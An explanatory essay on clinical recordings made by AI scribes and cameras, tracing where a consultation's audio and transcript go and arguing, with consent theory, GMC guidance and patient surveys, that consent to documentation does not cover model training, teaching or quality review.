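# Reusing clinical recordings: why consent for documentation does not cover AI training, quality measurement or teaching

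## What is recorded in clinical care, and what are the recordings used for?

A clinical recording is an audio or video recording of patient care, together with any transcript made from it. Doctors filmed operations and consultations for teaching long before AI. In many clinics, software now records entire routine appointments and drafts the doctor's note from the conversation. The same recording can also be used to help a team review its own work, teach students, improve a commercial AI model or compile a hospital's quality statistics. Patients usually hear about only one of these uses, or only that someone would like to record.

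Ambient scribes, software that records a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the note, probably produce more clinical recordings today than all other sources combined. Emergency departments mostly use video. Cameras and microphones around the bed record resuscitations and the treatment of major injuries, and paramedics in some services wear body cameras. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Geneva on recording children's emergencies, describes one system that recognises what several people around a trauma bed are doing at the same moment and another that predicts from a short clip whether a patient will need admission.

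Keyhole surgery and endoscopy already put a camera inside the patient, so the surgical team only has to save the video. Trainees in general practice and psychiatry also record consultations so that a supervisor can review them afterwards. Patients make recordings too, and they control those files themselves. In 2022, Megan Prictor and Nikka Milani of the University of Melbourne cited US research in which roughly one patient in five had recorded a visit.

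Estimates of AI scribe use depend on what is counted. Doximity, a professional network for US doctors, found that 29% of surveyed physicians used ambient listening or AI scribes in the winter of 2025–26, up from 20% the previous spring. The American Medical Association asked a broader question in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) and got nearly the same result, with 28% using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. Adoption is much higher when institutions are counted. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), by Ilana Graetz and a colleague at Emory University, found that 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals on Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, had adopted a scribe by June 2025, or 62.6%. The study counted every hospital in a health system that had installed a scribe or was installing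 one, however many of its doctors used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* gives 68% for health systems. Use is also far above average at some large organisations. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco use scribes, and that Kaiser Permanente had more than 2.5 million scribed encounters in the 14 months to December 2024.

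### One consultation, copy by copy

Suppose a patient has a half-hour visit about joint pain at a clinic that uses Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's AI scribe. Microsoft has published an unusually full account of where the data goes.

A pilot at the University of Pennsylvania's health system had clinicians confirm consent with the patient and anybody else present, then press a record button in a phone app (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025: *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*). Michael Turken, a San Francisco physician, told the New York Times that some busy doctors ask only whether the patient minds a tool that helps with notes, without mentioning an audio recording (2026, reprinted in The Star as *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*).

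Recording products send the audio out of the consulting room. Dragon Copilot streams it to the cloud during the conversation. Other products, such as Noteless, the scribe in *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, send the whole recording when the consultation ends. Mara Gordon, a family doctor in New Jersey, records on her own smartphone, and in NPR's *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence* (2026) she explains that the conversation goes to a cloud service and does not stay on her device.

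Speech recognition then produces a transcript with each turn labelled by speaker, and a language model uses it to draft a note. At Penn the draft usually reached the clinician in under a minute. The clinician corrects and signs the draft, and the signed note enters the patient's medical record. Microsoft also collects the corrections and the signed note. These are valuable to a developer because comparing a draft with its correction shows where the model went wrong.

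According to Microsoft's privacy white paper, the company also copies selected audio, transcripts, notes and corrections to a separate research environment, anonymises them within 90 days of capture, and trains its models only on the anonymised data. The white paper lists research environments in the US and the EU but none for Canadian or British customers. Vendors differ in how far they reuse recordings this way.

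| Copy | Who holds it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of the visit | Microsoft's cloud | Up to 90 days |
| Transcript with speakers labelled | Microsoft's cloud; the clinician can read it while working on the note | Up to 90 days |
| Draft note | Microsoft's cloud, and the clinician's screen | Up to 90 days |
| Corrections, and Microsoft's copy of the signed note | Microsoft | As the contract with the hospital provides |
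| Signed note | The hospital's or clinic's medical record | Years, under the law on medical records |
| Anonymised audio, transcript, notes and corrections | Microsoft's research environment | The white paper sets no end date |

Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives the 90-day limit for audio and transcripts, and 180 days for a clinician's own dictation, which is kept longer so that the software can adapt to the clinician's voice. UCLA Health keeps scribe audio and transcripts for 14 days, its chief AI officer told the Times, and a few weeks to a few months is typical. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* can mislead users about retention, because according to one answer audio files "aren't retained after processing", while according to the next the service keeps audio for up to 90 days. This probably means that the nurse cannot play the audio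 back, although Microsoft still has it.

Patients may not be able to get the recording either. In August 2026 a trial judge in Washington State refused a patient the recording of a telehealth visit during which the doctor withdrew from treating her. The judge held that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and was therefore outside the patient's right to her records, according to Henry in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. This is one trial court applying one state's statute, but there are hardly any other rulings on the question.

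Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in December 2025 that most US healthcare institutions, perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final, chiefly because a lawyer could demand them in a malpractice suit. According to a patient group's summary, IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), this claim rests on conversations among colleagues, since institutions do not publish their retention policies. In a hypothetical case repeated in the summary, a patient describes back pain "like fire across the side" that hurts to the touch but not with movement, which might suggest shingles without a rash, but the note records musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy. Only the transcript would let anyone find the error later. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* points out that keeping recordings and transcripts also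 has risks, because a thief can steal stored audio and a court may find that the transcript and signed note disagree.

### Five uses of one recording

De Masi and colleagues list five purposes that a single recording may serve at once: documentation, debriefing, teaching, algorithm development and institutional quality metrics. They call this *purpose multiplicity*. Each purpose has its own audience, risks and rules, and in their view consent to one does not extend to another. Their evidence comes from earlier literature, including a 2018 paper on filming newborn resuscitation by Mirjam den Boer and colleagues, who found that ethical requirements differ depending on whether hospitals use the same footage for quality assurance, research or education.

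Documentation is the use patients know about, and it has a modest benefit. In the Penn pilot, the time 46 clinicians spent writing notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment, and they reported much less distraction while talking with patients. In debriefing, the team watches recordings of its own work to learn from it. De Masi and colleagues cite evidence that debriefing improves newborn resuscitation. In teaching, the recording is shown to people who took no part in the care.

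Recordings from Suki, another scribe vendor, have been used for algorithm development. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, researchers screened 930 visits from Suki's October 2024 production database and found 126 that they could use. Staff went through the audio and transcripts to pick out visits with nothing that could identify the patient, so even this careful privacy step involved strangers listening to consultations.

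Hospitals can use recordings to measure the quality of care. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) want hospitals to use transcripts for clinical audit, which they define as comparing recorded practice with explicit criteria set in advance. For example, a transcript could show whether a surgeon discussed the non-surgical options, a discussion the note may leave out.

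| Use | Audience | Form of data needed | How long the task needs it | Who benefits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Treating clinician, later clinicians, the patient | Identifiable audio, then a transcript | Until the clinician has checked and signed the note | Patient and clinician | The draft omits or invents something and nobody notices |
| Debriefing | The team that gave the care | Usually video with sound, since who did what is the point | Until the team has met: days or weeks | The team and its next patients | Review turns into blame; staff become guarded |
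| Teaching | Students, trainees and staff from outside the case | Short clips, often with names and faces removed | As long as teachers use the case, possibly years | Learners and future patients | A viewer recognises the patient; copies spread |
| Algorithm development | Engineers, annotators, the vendor | Many recordings or transcripts, ideally with corrected notes | Months or years, for building and retesting models | The vendor, its customers, future patients | Someone re-identifies a patient; the patient cannot withdraw |
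| Institutional quality metrics | Quality staff, auditors, sometimes managers | Transcripts that mark time and speaker | Audio for a brief accuracy check, transcripts until the audit closes | The hospital and future patients | Surveillance and discipline; poorer accuracy for some accents and languages |

The uses conflict most clearly over how long to keep the audio. A clinic that wants only a written record can delete the audio as soon as the doctor has signed the note. This protects privacy better, but nobody can then check the transcript against what people said. Misrai and colleagues propose keeping audio for a short fixed period and then only transcripts without names. Their list of legitimate purposes also includes helping patients remember what the doctor told them and providing evidence in disputes, neither of which De Masi and colleagues mention. The five uses are a convenient grouping,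 and a particular hospital may have more in mind.

Consent forms can blur even these five uses, because "training" has two meanings. De Masi and colleagues write "training" when they mean teaching staff, and "algorithmic training" for models. The law firm McDermott, advising providers on reasons to keep scribe recordings, lists "model training, provider training, and quality control" side by side. A form that asks permission to use a recording "for training purposes" could cover a seminar with six junior doctors or a dataset for a commercial product, and a patient who pictures the seminar has no reason to ask about the dataset.

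### Who else is on the recording

A microphone in a consulting room records everyone in it. McDermott advises asking relatives and other people present for their own consent, and warns that some tools keep recording when a caller mutes the line or after someone hangs up. The recording includes an interpreter's voice from beginning to end, as well as the voices of the clinicians and of any trainee sitting in, who may have more to fear from a quality review than the patient does. In a resuscitation, the camera may film a dozen staff and two distressed parents.

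Recordings also include remarks about people who are not in the room. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. Ten described unwanted material in the draft notes, such as casual remarks about family members. The doctor can delete such a remark from the note, but it stays in the transcript until the vendor deletes the transcript.

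### The words for permission

*Consent to record* is agreement to audio or video recording. Misrai and colleagues distinguish it from consent to care and from the legal basis for what happens to the data afterwards. In principle, a patient can accept treatment and refuse recording. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss a hypothetical patient who refuses but gives in after an assistant says that "most patients consent" and the doctor mentions relying on the tool. The patient had meant to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms might be causing new symptoms, but now says nothing about it.

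*Use-specific consent* is agreement to one named use of a recording. A person can, for example, agree to its use for the clinical note but refuse its use in teaching. De Masi and colleagues want hospitals to ask families for this kind of consent within 48 hours of an emergency.

*Implied consent* is agreement that others infer from what a person does. In the Penn pilot, patients agreed aloud to the scribe, whereas the researchers treated a clinician's answers to the opening survey as implied consent to join the project. Inferring consent is reasonable when the act is closely tied to the permission. Someone who holds out an arm for a blood test is probably agreeing to the test, but the gesture is weak evidence that they agree to anything a laboratory might do with the sample two years later.

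*Primary use* means use for the care of the patient on the recording, including writing the note. Any other use is *secondary use*, even when the hospital has good reasons for it and the data stays in the hospital. The distinction is less clear in practice. In its white paper, Microsoft treats improving its models as part of providing the scribe, which makes a secondary use look like part of the primary one. The Washington judge classed making the note itself as administrative.

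*De-identification* means removing or altering details so that nobody can reasonably link data to a person. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can do this by removing listed identifiers such as names, addresses, phone numbers and biometrics, after which the law no longer applies to the data. Gerke and Simon warn that others can often re-identify people by combining datasets, and that recordings are a special problem because a voice can itself identify someone. The hospital can alter the voice, or destroy the audio and keep a cleaned transcript, but without the audio, transcription errors are very hard to catch. *Pseudonymised* data has a code in place of the name, which whoever holds the key can reverse, and European law still treats it as personal data. Microsoft says in its white paper that its models learn "solely on anonymized data", but its FAQ page describes the data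 for model improvement as "deidentified or pseudonymized". Patients in Europe keep legal rights over pseudonymised data, but not once it is anonymised. If a patient there later revokes consent, Microsoft will, at the hospital's request, delete data it can still link to the person, but not the anonymised copies it has already made.

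## Why does agreeing to one use not cover the others?

De Masi and colleagues claim that consent to one use does not extend to another, but they give no argument for it. Roughly, the reason is that consent permits an act as the person who agreed understood it. The five uses are different acts because they differ in audience, duration, risk, beneficiary and whether anybody can undo them. A patient who agrees to one use has therefore neither agreed to nor refused the others, because nobody has asked about them.

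### What a "yes" permits

Millum and Bromwich explain in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018) that by consenting, a competent adult can permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. Philosophers call the range of acts a person permits the *scope* of consent.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that people always consent to something under a description, and that their consent does not carry over to other descriptions, even closely related ones. Belief works the same way. Someone can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is bright, because they may not know that the two are the same object. A patient can likewise agree that software will take notes without agreeing that a company will store her voice, even if one tap on a phone does both. O'Neill's own example is a patient who agrees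 to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean. In her view, this patient has not consented to receiving the bad news.

O'Neill says that consent does not extend even to the logical implications or consequences of what a person agreed to. Read literally, this is too strict for a clinic, because a patient who agreed to an AI-drafted note might not have agreed to the doctor replaying a muffled sentence. O'Neill accepts results like this and concludes that consent can justify rather little. But most people would say that the patient's agreement covered the replay, and a good account of the scope of consent should explain why.

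Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of letting a friend stay in your summer home. Whether the friend may also bring a partner or a dog depends, on one account, on what you intended to permit, and on another, on what you successfully communicated. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), the philosopher Tom Dougherty defends a third account, based on evidence. An act is within scope if the available evidence, together with any evidence the other person has a duty to gather, sufficiently supports the interpretation that you meant to permit it. Conventions and past dealings count as evidence, and more evidence is needed when a misunderstanding would have serious consequences. Evidence counts only if both sides must reasonably accept that it bears on what the agreement meant.

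On all three accounts, a patient's agreement to an AI-drafted note does not cover model training. A patient who has never heard of model training cannot have intended to permit it, and the clinic cannot have understood her as permitting it. The evidence also suggests that she agreed only to notes, because that is what the clinic asked about. A patient who has never seen the vendor's contract has no reason to accept it as evidence of what she meant, though it may treat improving the vendor's models as part of the service. The accounts differ only in smaller cases. If a patient says yes to the scribe but privately objects to anyone replaying the audio, the replay is outside the scope of her consent on the intention account and inside it on Dougherty's.

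Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, objects that Dougherty merges the question of whether a person consented with the question of whether the other party checked properly. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English and the doctor is unsure that she understood. Dougherty's view implies that the biopsy is outside her consent until the evidence improves. Ichikawa thinks that she may well have consented, and that a doctor who goes ahead without checking is careless with her but does not assault her. The same disagreement arises when a patient signs a form that allows recordings to be used "for training purposes". For Dougherty, the form does not cover a commercial dataset unless the evidence shows that the patient meant to include one. Ichikawa's view allows that she may have agreed to the dataset, but the hospital still wrongs her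 by not finding out, so both views imply that the hospital should ask.

Withholding information can also make a patient's agreement invalid. Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) gives the example of a physician who does not tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile. The man is unwilling to become sterile, and signs the form only because the physician failed to inform him, so the physician cannot rely on his signature. If the man would have signed anyway, the physician has been negligent but the consent is valid. Likewise, a clinic that does not tell patients about the vendor's plans can rely on the agreement of those who would not have minded, but not of those who would have refused, and it cannot tell which patients are which.

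### Privacy as the right kind of flow

Helen Nissenbaum of Cornell Tech bases her theory of privacy, *contextual integrity*, on how information moves, and treats a person's agreement as only one part of that. She set out the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). *The danger of contextual integrity*, an article that criticises it, says it has become perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. Nissenbaum distinguishes privacy from secrecy, and thinks a practice violates privacy when information flows in a way that breaks the legitimate norms of the setting it came from, such as health care or education.

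Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) describes an information flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the condition on which it passes, called the *transmission principle*. Consent is one transmission principle, and others include confidentiality, legal compulsion, reciprocity and sale. When a patient describes her joint pain for the note, the clinician receives her symptoms and history in confidence, for treatment. When the transcript reaches a vendor's engineers for model training, the recipient is different and a commercial contract governs the transfer.

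A hospital therefore cannot defend a new use by pointing out that it already has the recording. Nissenbaum rejects the similar argument that court records can go online because they were already public in the courthouse. Putting the same documents online changes who receives them and under what conditions.

Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin ran two large studies to test whether ordinary people think in these terms. They varied the details of an information flow in short scenarios and found that people respond to all five parameters. When a description leaves a parameter out, people interpret it differently. So if a clinic asks permission to record without naming the recipients, two patients who both say yes may have agreed to different things.

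The five parameters do not include use, which matters for clinical recordings. A head of department might watch a video with the team for debriefing, and then use the same video in a doctor's annual appraisal. The people and the information are the same, and only the use has changed. Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, partly because HIPAA's privacy rules refer to it so often. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded because of company takeovers, in which a buyer can acquire data that the seller could not have sent it directly. A buyer could acquire a scribe vendor's archive in this way.

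The theory also favours established practice, and Nissenbaum concedes that some practices are established only because they suit powerful people. Hospitals have taught from patients' cases for generations, so the theory favours teaching, perhaps more than many patients would. AI scribes have hardly any established norms, and in such cases Nissenbaum would map how the information flows and then evaluate that flow directly.

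### From correcting the note to training a model

Suppose a clinic asks a patient whether software may record her visit so that it can write the note, and she says yes. Five things could then happen to the recording.

A patient's agreement to be recorded for documentation covers the clinician replaying the audio to correct the note. The audience, purpose and main beneficiary are the ones the patient had in mind, and anyone who agrees to a note wants it to be right.

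*The hospital samples notes for accuracy.* This is the hardest case because checking notes against transcripts supports what she agreed to, but new people read the transcript and most of the benefit goes to later patients. The rules of the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, depend on who does the checking. Its *Confidentiality* guidance allows the team that gave the care, or staff who support it, to use identifiable information for local clinical audit on the basis of implied consent. Anonymised information must be impracticable for the purpose, and patients must have easy access to an explanation of the audit and of their right to object. If a patient still objects after hearing why the information is needed, the doctor should leave her out where practicable. Outside auditors, such as a firm hired to check the same notes, need anonymised information, explicit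 consent or another legal basis.

The GMC's *Disclosure for local clinical audit* illustrates the rule with a fictional family doctor, Dr Khalid, who wants a temporary nurse to audit his diabetes patients' records. He worries that patients may be uneasy about a use "they were not led to expect". A few weeks before the audit, he puts up a poster and has the practice's website and leaflet updated. A handful of patients ask questions but nobody formally objects, so he goes ahead.

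These patients probably have not consented. O'Neill warns that silence may mean only that people did not notice, or that they expect to be worse off if they object. Dr Khalid has given patients notice and a way to opt out, which seems fair for a low-risk use close to care. In *Signalling Standards for Progress*, Dove and Taylor (2021) argue that the UK's common law of confidentiality should stop relying on consent as the normal justification for direct care and local audit. For research, they want data protection law to adopt consent as the normal justification.

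A patient who agrees to a recording for documentation has not agreed to a manager using it to score the clinician. Scoring examines the clinician, and the patient cannot agree on the clinician's behalf. The patient may also have her own reasons to object, for example if her doctor spent an extra ten minutes talking about her divorce and the manager marks the visit as too long.

Showing the recording to a class is also outside the agreement. Patients at a teaching hospital may expect students at the bedside, where they can see them and ask them to leave, but they cannot see who is watching a video. Gerke and Simon describe an extreme American case, *US v Hollern*, in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms that allowed recording and use for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in how to sell long courses of treatment, "preferably paid for in advance".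 According to Gerke and Simon, prosecutors won a criminal conviction under the federal wiretap law because he did not have proper consent.

Training a vendor's model is the use furthest from what the patient agreed to. Her data goes to a company she may never have heard of, the benefit is largely commercial, and she may not be able to withdraw the data once the vendor has anonymised it. She may know that software companies learn from their users' data, but that does not show she meant to allow it with her medical history.

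A reasonable patient would probably expect the clinician to correct the note and would not be shocked if people close to her care checked it, but she would be surprised by the other three uses. MDDUS, a UK medical defence organisation, advises in *Accessing patient records* that doctors should generally ask for explicit consent if they suspect that a patient would be surprised to learn how her information will be used. The weakness of this test is that doctors have to guess what would surprise patients, which surveys can measure directly.

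Dove and Taylor distinguish three signals of agreement, in increasing order of clarity: not objecting, a deliberate act such as a nod that makes agreement unambiguous, and a spoken or written statement. They call for a clearer signal as the risk of a use grows and as it becomes more doubtful that the person wants it. By this standard, silence after proper notice might be enough for the accuracy check, while the manager, the class and the vendor would each need an explicit statement if they rely on consent.

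### Reuse without consent is not always wrong

Consent to a note does not extend to other uses, but reuse without consent is not necessarily wrong, because consent is only one of the things that can justify using a patient's information. For example, doctors must report certain infectious diseases to the authorities. Patients do not agree to this by coming to an appointment, but few people think that the report wrongs them.

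The GMC accepts four grounds for disclosing identifiable information: a legal requirement, explicit consent, a statutory process that sets aside the duty of confidentiality, and, exceptionally, the public interest. Nissenbaum similarly treats a broken norm as a violation on its face that may still be justified. To decide, she weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values such as fairness, and the purposes of the setting. In health care, those purposes can support either keeping information private or sharing it. Patients who fear where their information will go may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms them and others. But public health officials may need a patient's information to trace a contagious disease, even if the patient would prefer to keep it private.

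A hospital that relies on a justification other than consent should say so, and not claim that the patient consented. Other justifications are also limited in scope. A good public-interest reason for auditing sepsis care does not allow a hospital to sell the same transcripts to a software company. The GMC asks doctors to make a separate assessment each time they rely on the public interest. Whether a hospital should go without consent is a separate question, and the answer depends on the use.

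### The General Medical Council's rules on recordings

The GMC's *Making and using visual and audio recordings of patients* (2011, last updated in December 2024) distinguishes recordings made as part of a patient's care from those made for *secondary purposes*, which include teaching, research and the assessment of staff.

| Recording | Consent to make it | What the doctor should explain | Later use for something else |
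|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, ultrasound, endoscopic and keyhole images, images of internal organs | Included in consent to the procedure | Where practicable, that the procedure involves a recording and that others may use it in anonymised form | Allowed without consent once anonymised |
| Other recordings made as part of care | Required | Why the recording helps, what form it takes, that storage is secure and, wherever practicable, possible secondary uses | Allowed without consent if anonymised or coded; usually needs consent if the patient is identifiable |
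| Recordings made for teaching, research or assessing staff | Required beforehand, preferably in writing | Purpose and use, storage and how long it lasts, and the right to refuse or withdraw | Needs further consent if outside the scope of the original consent, unless an exception applies |

The GMC's *Recordings made as part of a patients care* sets out the same principle as De Masi and colleagues, that doctors must not use a recording outside the scope of the original consent without asking again. It makes a large exception for anonymised or coded recordings, which doctors can use for research, teaching or "other healthcare-related purposes" without consent. A coded recording is pseudonymised so that the recipient cannot identify the patient. If a recording still identifies the patient, the doctor will usually need the patient's consent, unless the law or a court requires the disclosure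 or the public interest justifies it.

The exception suits a video of keyhole gallbladder surgery better than a recorded conversation. The GMC warns that apparently insignificant details can identify a patient, and a half-hour consultation contains the patient's voice, job and family history. The GMC also wrote the guidance long before AI scribes existed, so it is unclear whether training a vendor's commercial model counts as a healthcare-related purpose. The guidance defines recordings to include audio and images but not copies of written records, so a scribe's transcript probably falls under the GMC's confidentiality rules instead.

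Recordings can be used for teaching long after they are made. The GMC has required consent for recordings outside a patient's care since 1997, but some doctors still had collections from before then. The GMC lets them keep teaching with anonymised recordings, and with identifiable ones if there is a record that the patient consented.

### Why one agreement at the start is not enough

A clinic could cover more uses by asking about all of them at the beginning of the visit. The argument from scope does not require a new question for every small step. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, show that consent can never be fully specific and argue that more specific consent is not always ethically better. A patient can agree to a broad class of uses if somebody describes the class to her. But a clinic cannot treat a "yes" to note-taking as that broader agreement,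 and asking about a longer list of uses at the start of the visit also has problems.

Before the visit, the patient does not know what the recording will contain. She may come about her knee and end up talking about her drinking. The GMC lets patients withdraw consent during or immediately after a recording made for secondary purposes, so they can decide once they know what they have said. This right does not help a patient who learns only months later that a vendor wants the transcript.

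The clinic also does not know all the later uses when it asks for consent, so nobody can describe them all to the patient. The vendor may build a new product or be sold to another company, and a teacher may discover years later that the consultation is a good example of a rare condition.

Adding more information to the form creates another problem. O'Neill points out that people already receive more fine print than they have time to read, and that illness makes it harder to weigh complicated choices. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), Nissenbaum finds the same flaw in asking people to accept website privacy notices, because it assumes they can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She wants settled rules on what others may collect and share, so that less depends on the moment of agreement.

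De Masi and colleagues describe a mismatch between consent given once and recordings used for years. In paediatrics the person entitled to decide may also change, because a three-year-old whose parent agreed to a recording will one day be old enough to object. The GMC asks doctors to use any opportunity to let a child who has become mature enough withdraw or change the parent's consent, if the child is identifiable and it is reasonably practicable to do what the child wants.

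## What do patients accept when each use is explained?

*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports whether 103 patients of NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, would agree to an AI scribe. After a brief explanation, 84 (81.6%) agreed. After a longer one that described the AI features, the data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed.

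All 103 said they had had a visit with a scribe. The researchers found them through Dscout, an app that recruits people for user research, and paid each $30 for an hour-long survey that covered both real visits and imagined situations. The team also observed and interviewed 18 clinicians from the scribe pilot.

Both percentages refer to the same 103 patients, so the longer explanation led at least 27 of the 84 who had agreed, about a third, to change their minds. If a clinic gave patients like these only the brief explanation, about a third of the consents it obtained could be invalid by Dougherty's standard for withheld information.

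In the same survey, 61 patients (59.2%) did not want the clinic to share their data with the scribe's vendor. Most scribes cannot work without this sharing because the software runs in the vendor's cloud. Since 84 patients had agreed to the scribe after the brief explanation, at least 42 must have accepted it while objecting to the sharing. At least 15 of the 61 still agreed after the longer explanation. They may have thought the benefit worth it, or taken "sharing" to mean something more than processing the audio.

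The longer explanation disclosed several facts at once, so the fall from 84 to 57 does not show whether people objected to the company, the storage or the AI itself. Patients were much less comfortable with AI that helps with diagnosis than with AI that writes notes, so some may have objected to the AI features without thinking about later uses of the recording. Experiments with tiered forms, which let people accept some uses and refuse others, can separate these reasons. A long explanation may also sound like a warning. One New York physician said that some patients wonder why the doctor has to ask at all.

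The sample was also unusual. The patients' average age was 37, about four in five had a college degree, and nearly half reported a household income of at least $100,000. Well-educated patients may understand more of a long explanation and so find more to object to, but people who sign up for a research app may worry less about their data than most people do. It is unclear from this study which effect is larger, so the 55% is not an estimate for patients in general.

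### Why almost nobody refuses at Kaiser Permanente

According to Lawrence and colleagues, an evaluation of the millions of scribed visits at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California found that fewer than 0.5% of patients refused when clinics had a standard way of notifying them, such as a sign or a spoken explanation.

The longer explanation in New York accounts for only part of the difference. Even after the brief explanation, 18.4% of the New York patients refused, more than thirty times Kaiser's rate. Much of the rest probably comes from the setting. Patients risk nothing by refusing in a survey, but in a consulting room they have to turn down a doctor whose help they need. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" asked one of the New York physicians. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* describes a small palliative care pilot in which all 21 patients with whom two resident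 doctors used the scribe had consented. If a clinic relies on a poster, a patient who wants to refuse has to raise the subject herself.

Clinicians also choose which patients to ask. Some in New York went by a "gut feeling" about who would dislike the scribe. One of the Toronto family doctors Huang and colleagues interviewed usually does not mention the scribe in a very sensitive appointment if the patient is new to it. At Kaiser, 63% of the 102 doctors who answered a survey used the scribe in every in-person visit, so the others left it off at least sometimes. If doctors don't ask the patients most likely to refuse, the refusal rate falls.

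Kaiser's patients may have had less to object to as well. According to the American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day*, the medical group wanted a product that did not need its patients' data for model training. Patients could read a one-page handout, clinics put up posters, and doctors obtained consent before using the scribe. This describes the early pilot, and Kaiser changed vendors before the wider rollout.

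Patients can mind a scribe without refusing it. When Kaiser surveyed 118 patients after scribed visits, two-thirds were comfortable with the technology, 26% were neutral and 8% felt some discomfort, which is at least sixteen times the refusal rate. Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026), in *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients after visits in which they could have declined the scribe, and 18.9% would not want the clinician to use it next time.

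Patients who have not yet encountered a scribe give similar answers. Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues surveyed 1,893 patients at the University of California, Davis before the scribe was introduced there, and 19% expected it to harm their visits (*Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*). At a fracture clinic in Watford, England, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) found that 26 of 54 patients were likely to opt in and 13 were unlikely to (*Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*).

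All these samples have weaknesses. The Stanford researchers do not know how many patients received the survey, and 60% of those who answered were 70 or older. At Davis only about one patient in five replied. The results by age also conflict. At Davis the youngest adults were the most sceptical, whereas in Watford patients over 60 were the most likely to want no AI at all. Even so, roughly a fifth of the patients in New York, Stanford, Davis and Watford would rather do without a scribe, while at Kaiser fewer than one in 200 told the clinic so. Kaiser's figure is good evidence that a scribe can operate without many refusals, but it is not evidence that patients accept uses the clinic did not mention.

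### Acceptance falls as the benefit moves away from the patient

Even within their own care, the New York patients' comfort with AI depended on the task. Most were comfortable with AI writing a routine note, but fewer than half were comfortable with it helping on a treatment plan, and fewer still with it helping on a diagnosis. Lawrence and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Kathiramalai and colleagues report no figures for quality review, debriefing or teaching. The nearest evidence for those uses comes from surveys about health data in general, and people may feel differently about a recording of their own voice.

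Patients' willingness to share data depends heavily on who receives it. In *Patient Perceptions and Acceptance of Blockchain-Based Health Data Sharing in Oncology*, a survey of 110 cancer patients, most were comfortable sharing information with health professionals, about half trusted hospitals with it, and few trusted drug companies. But *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* found that almost three-quarters of South Korean respondents would give third parties their medical records for health AI. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management*, a review, cites a similar result for research in Germany.

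| Survey | What people were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | AI for a routine note | 63.1% comfortable |
| Lawrence and colleagues | AI for a treatment plan | 42.7% comfortable |
| Lawrence and colleagues | AI for a diagnosis | 30.1% comfortable |
| Lawrence and colleagues | Sharing data with the scribe's vendor | 59.2% did not want it |
| *Patient Perceptions and Acceptance of Blockchain-Based Health Data Sharing in Oncology* | Sharing data with health professionals, hospitals, drug companies, the government | 79.1%, 51.8%, 15.5% and 10% comfortable or trusting |
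| *Advancing artificial intelligence ethics in health and genomics* | Giving third parties medical records for future health AI | 72.8% willing |
| *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* | Sharing anonymised data for research | 79% willing |

The high figures do not contradict the low ones, because the questions differed. Korean respondents were asked about a future technology, and "third parties" could mean a university hospital or an advertising firm. The German question specified anonymised data and research. Lawrence and colleagues asked about the vendor of a product already in the consulting room. As Nissenbaum and Martin found, people fill in the details a question leaves out, and a respondent who pictures a hospital laboratory will be more willing to agree than one who pictures a software company.

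People also care who makes money. In *Attitudes of Longitudinal Study Participants and Members of the Public*, 85% of about 1,560 respondents were very or somewhat concerned that others could profit from their data. The question used advertising as its example, which people probably find more objectionable than improving a scribe. Participants in the eight UK focus groups of *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* trusted universities and were suspicious of companies, but would accept a company's involvement if it clearly benefited patients. On this evidence, a vendor that wants to train models on recordings would do better to show patients what they gain from the training than to describe it as part of the service.

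Among the cancer patients, 83.6% were more willing to share their data if anonymity and encryption were guaranteed. The UK focus groups considered anonymisation essential but doubted that it works reliably, especially for people with rare conditions.

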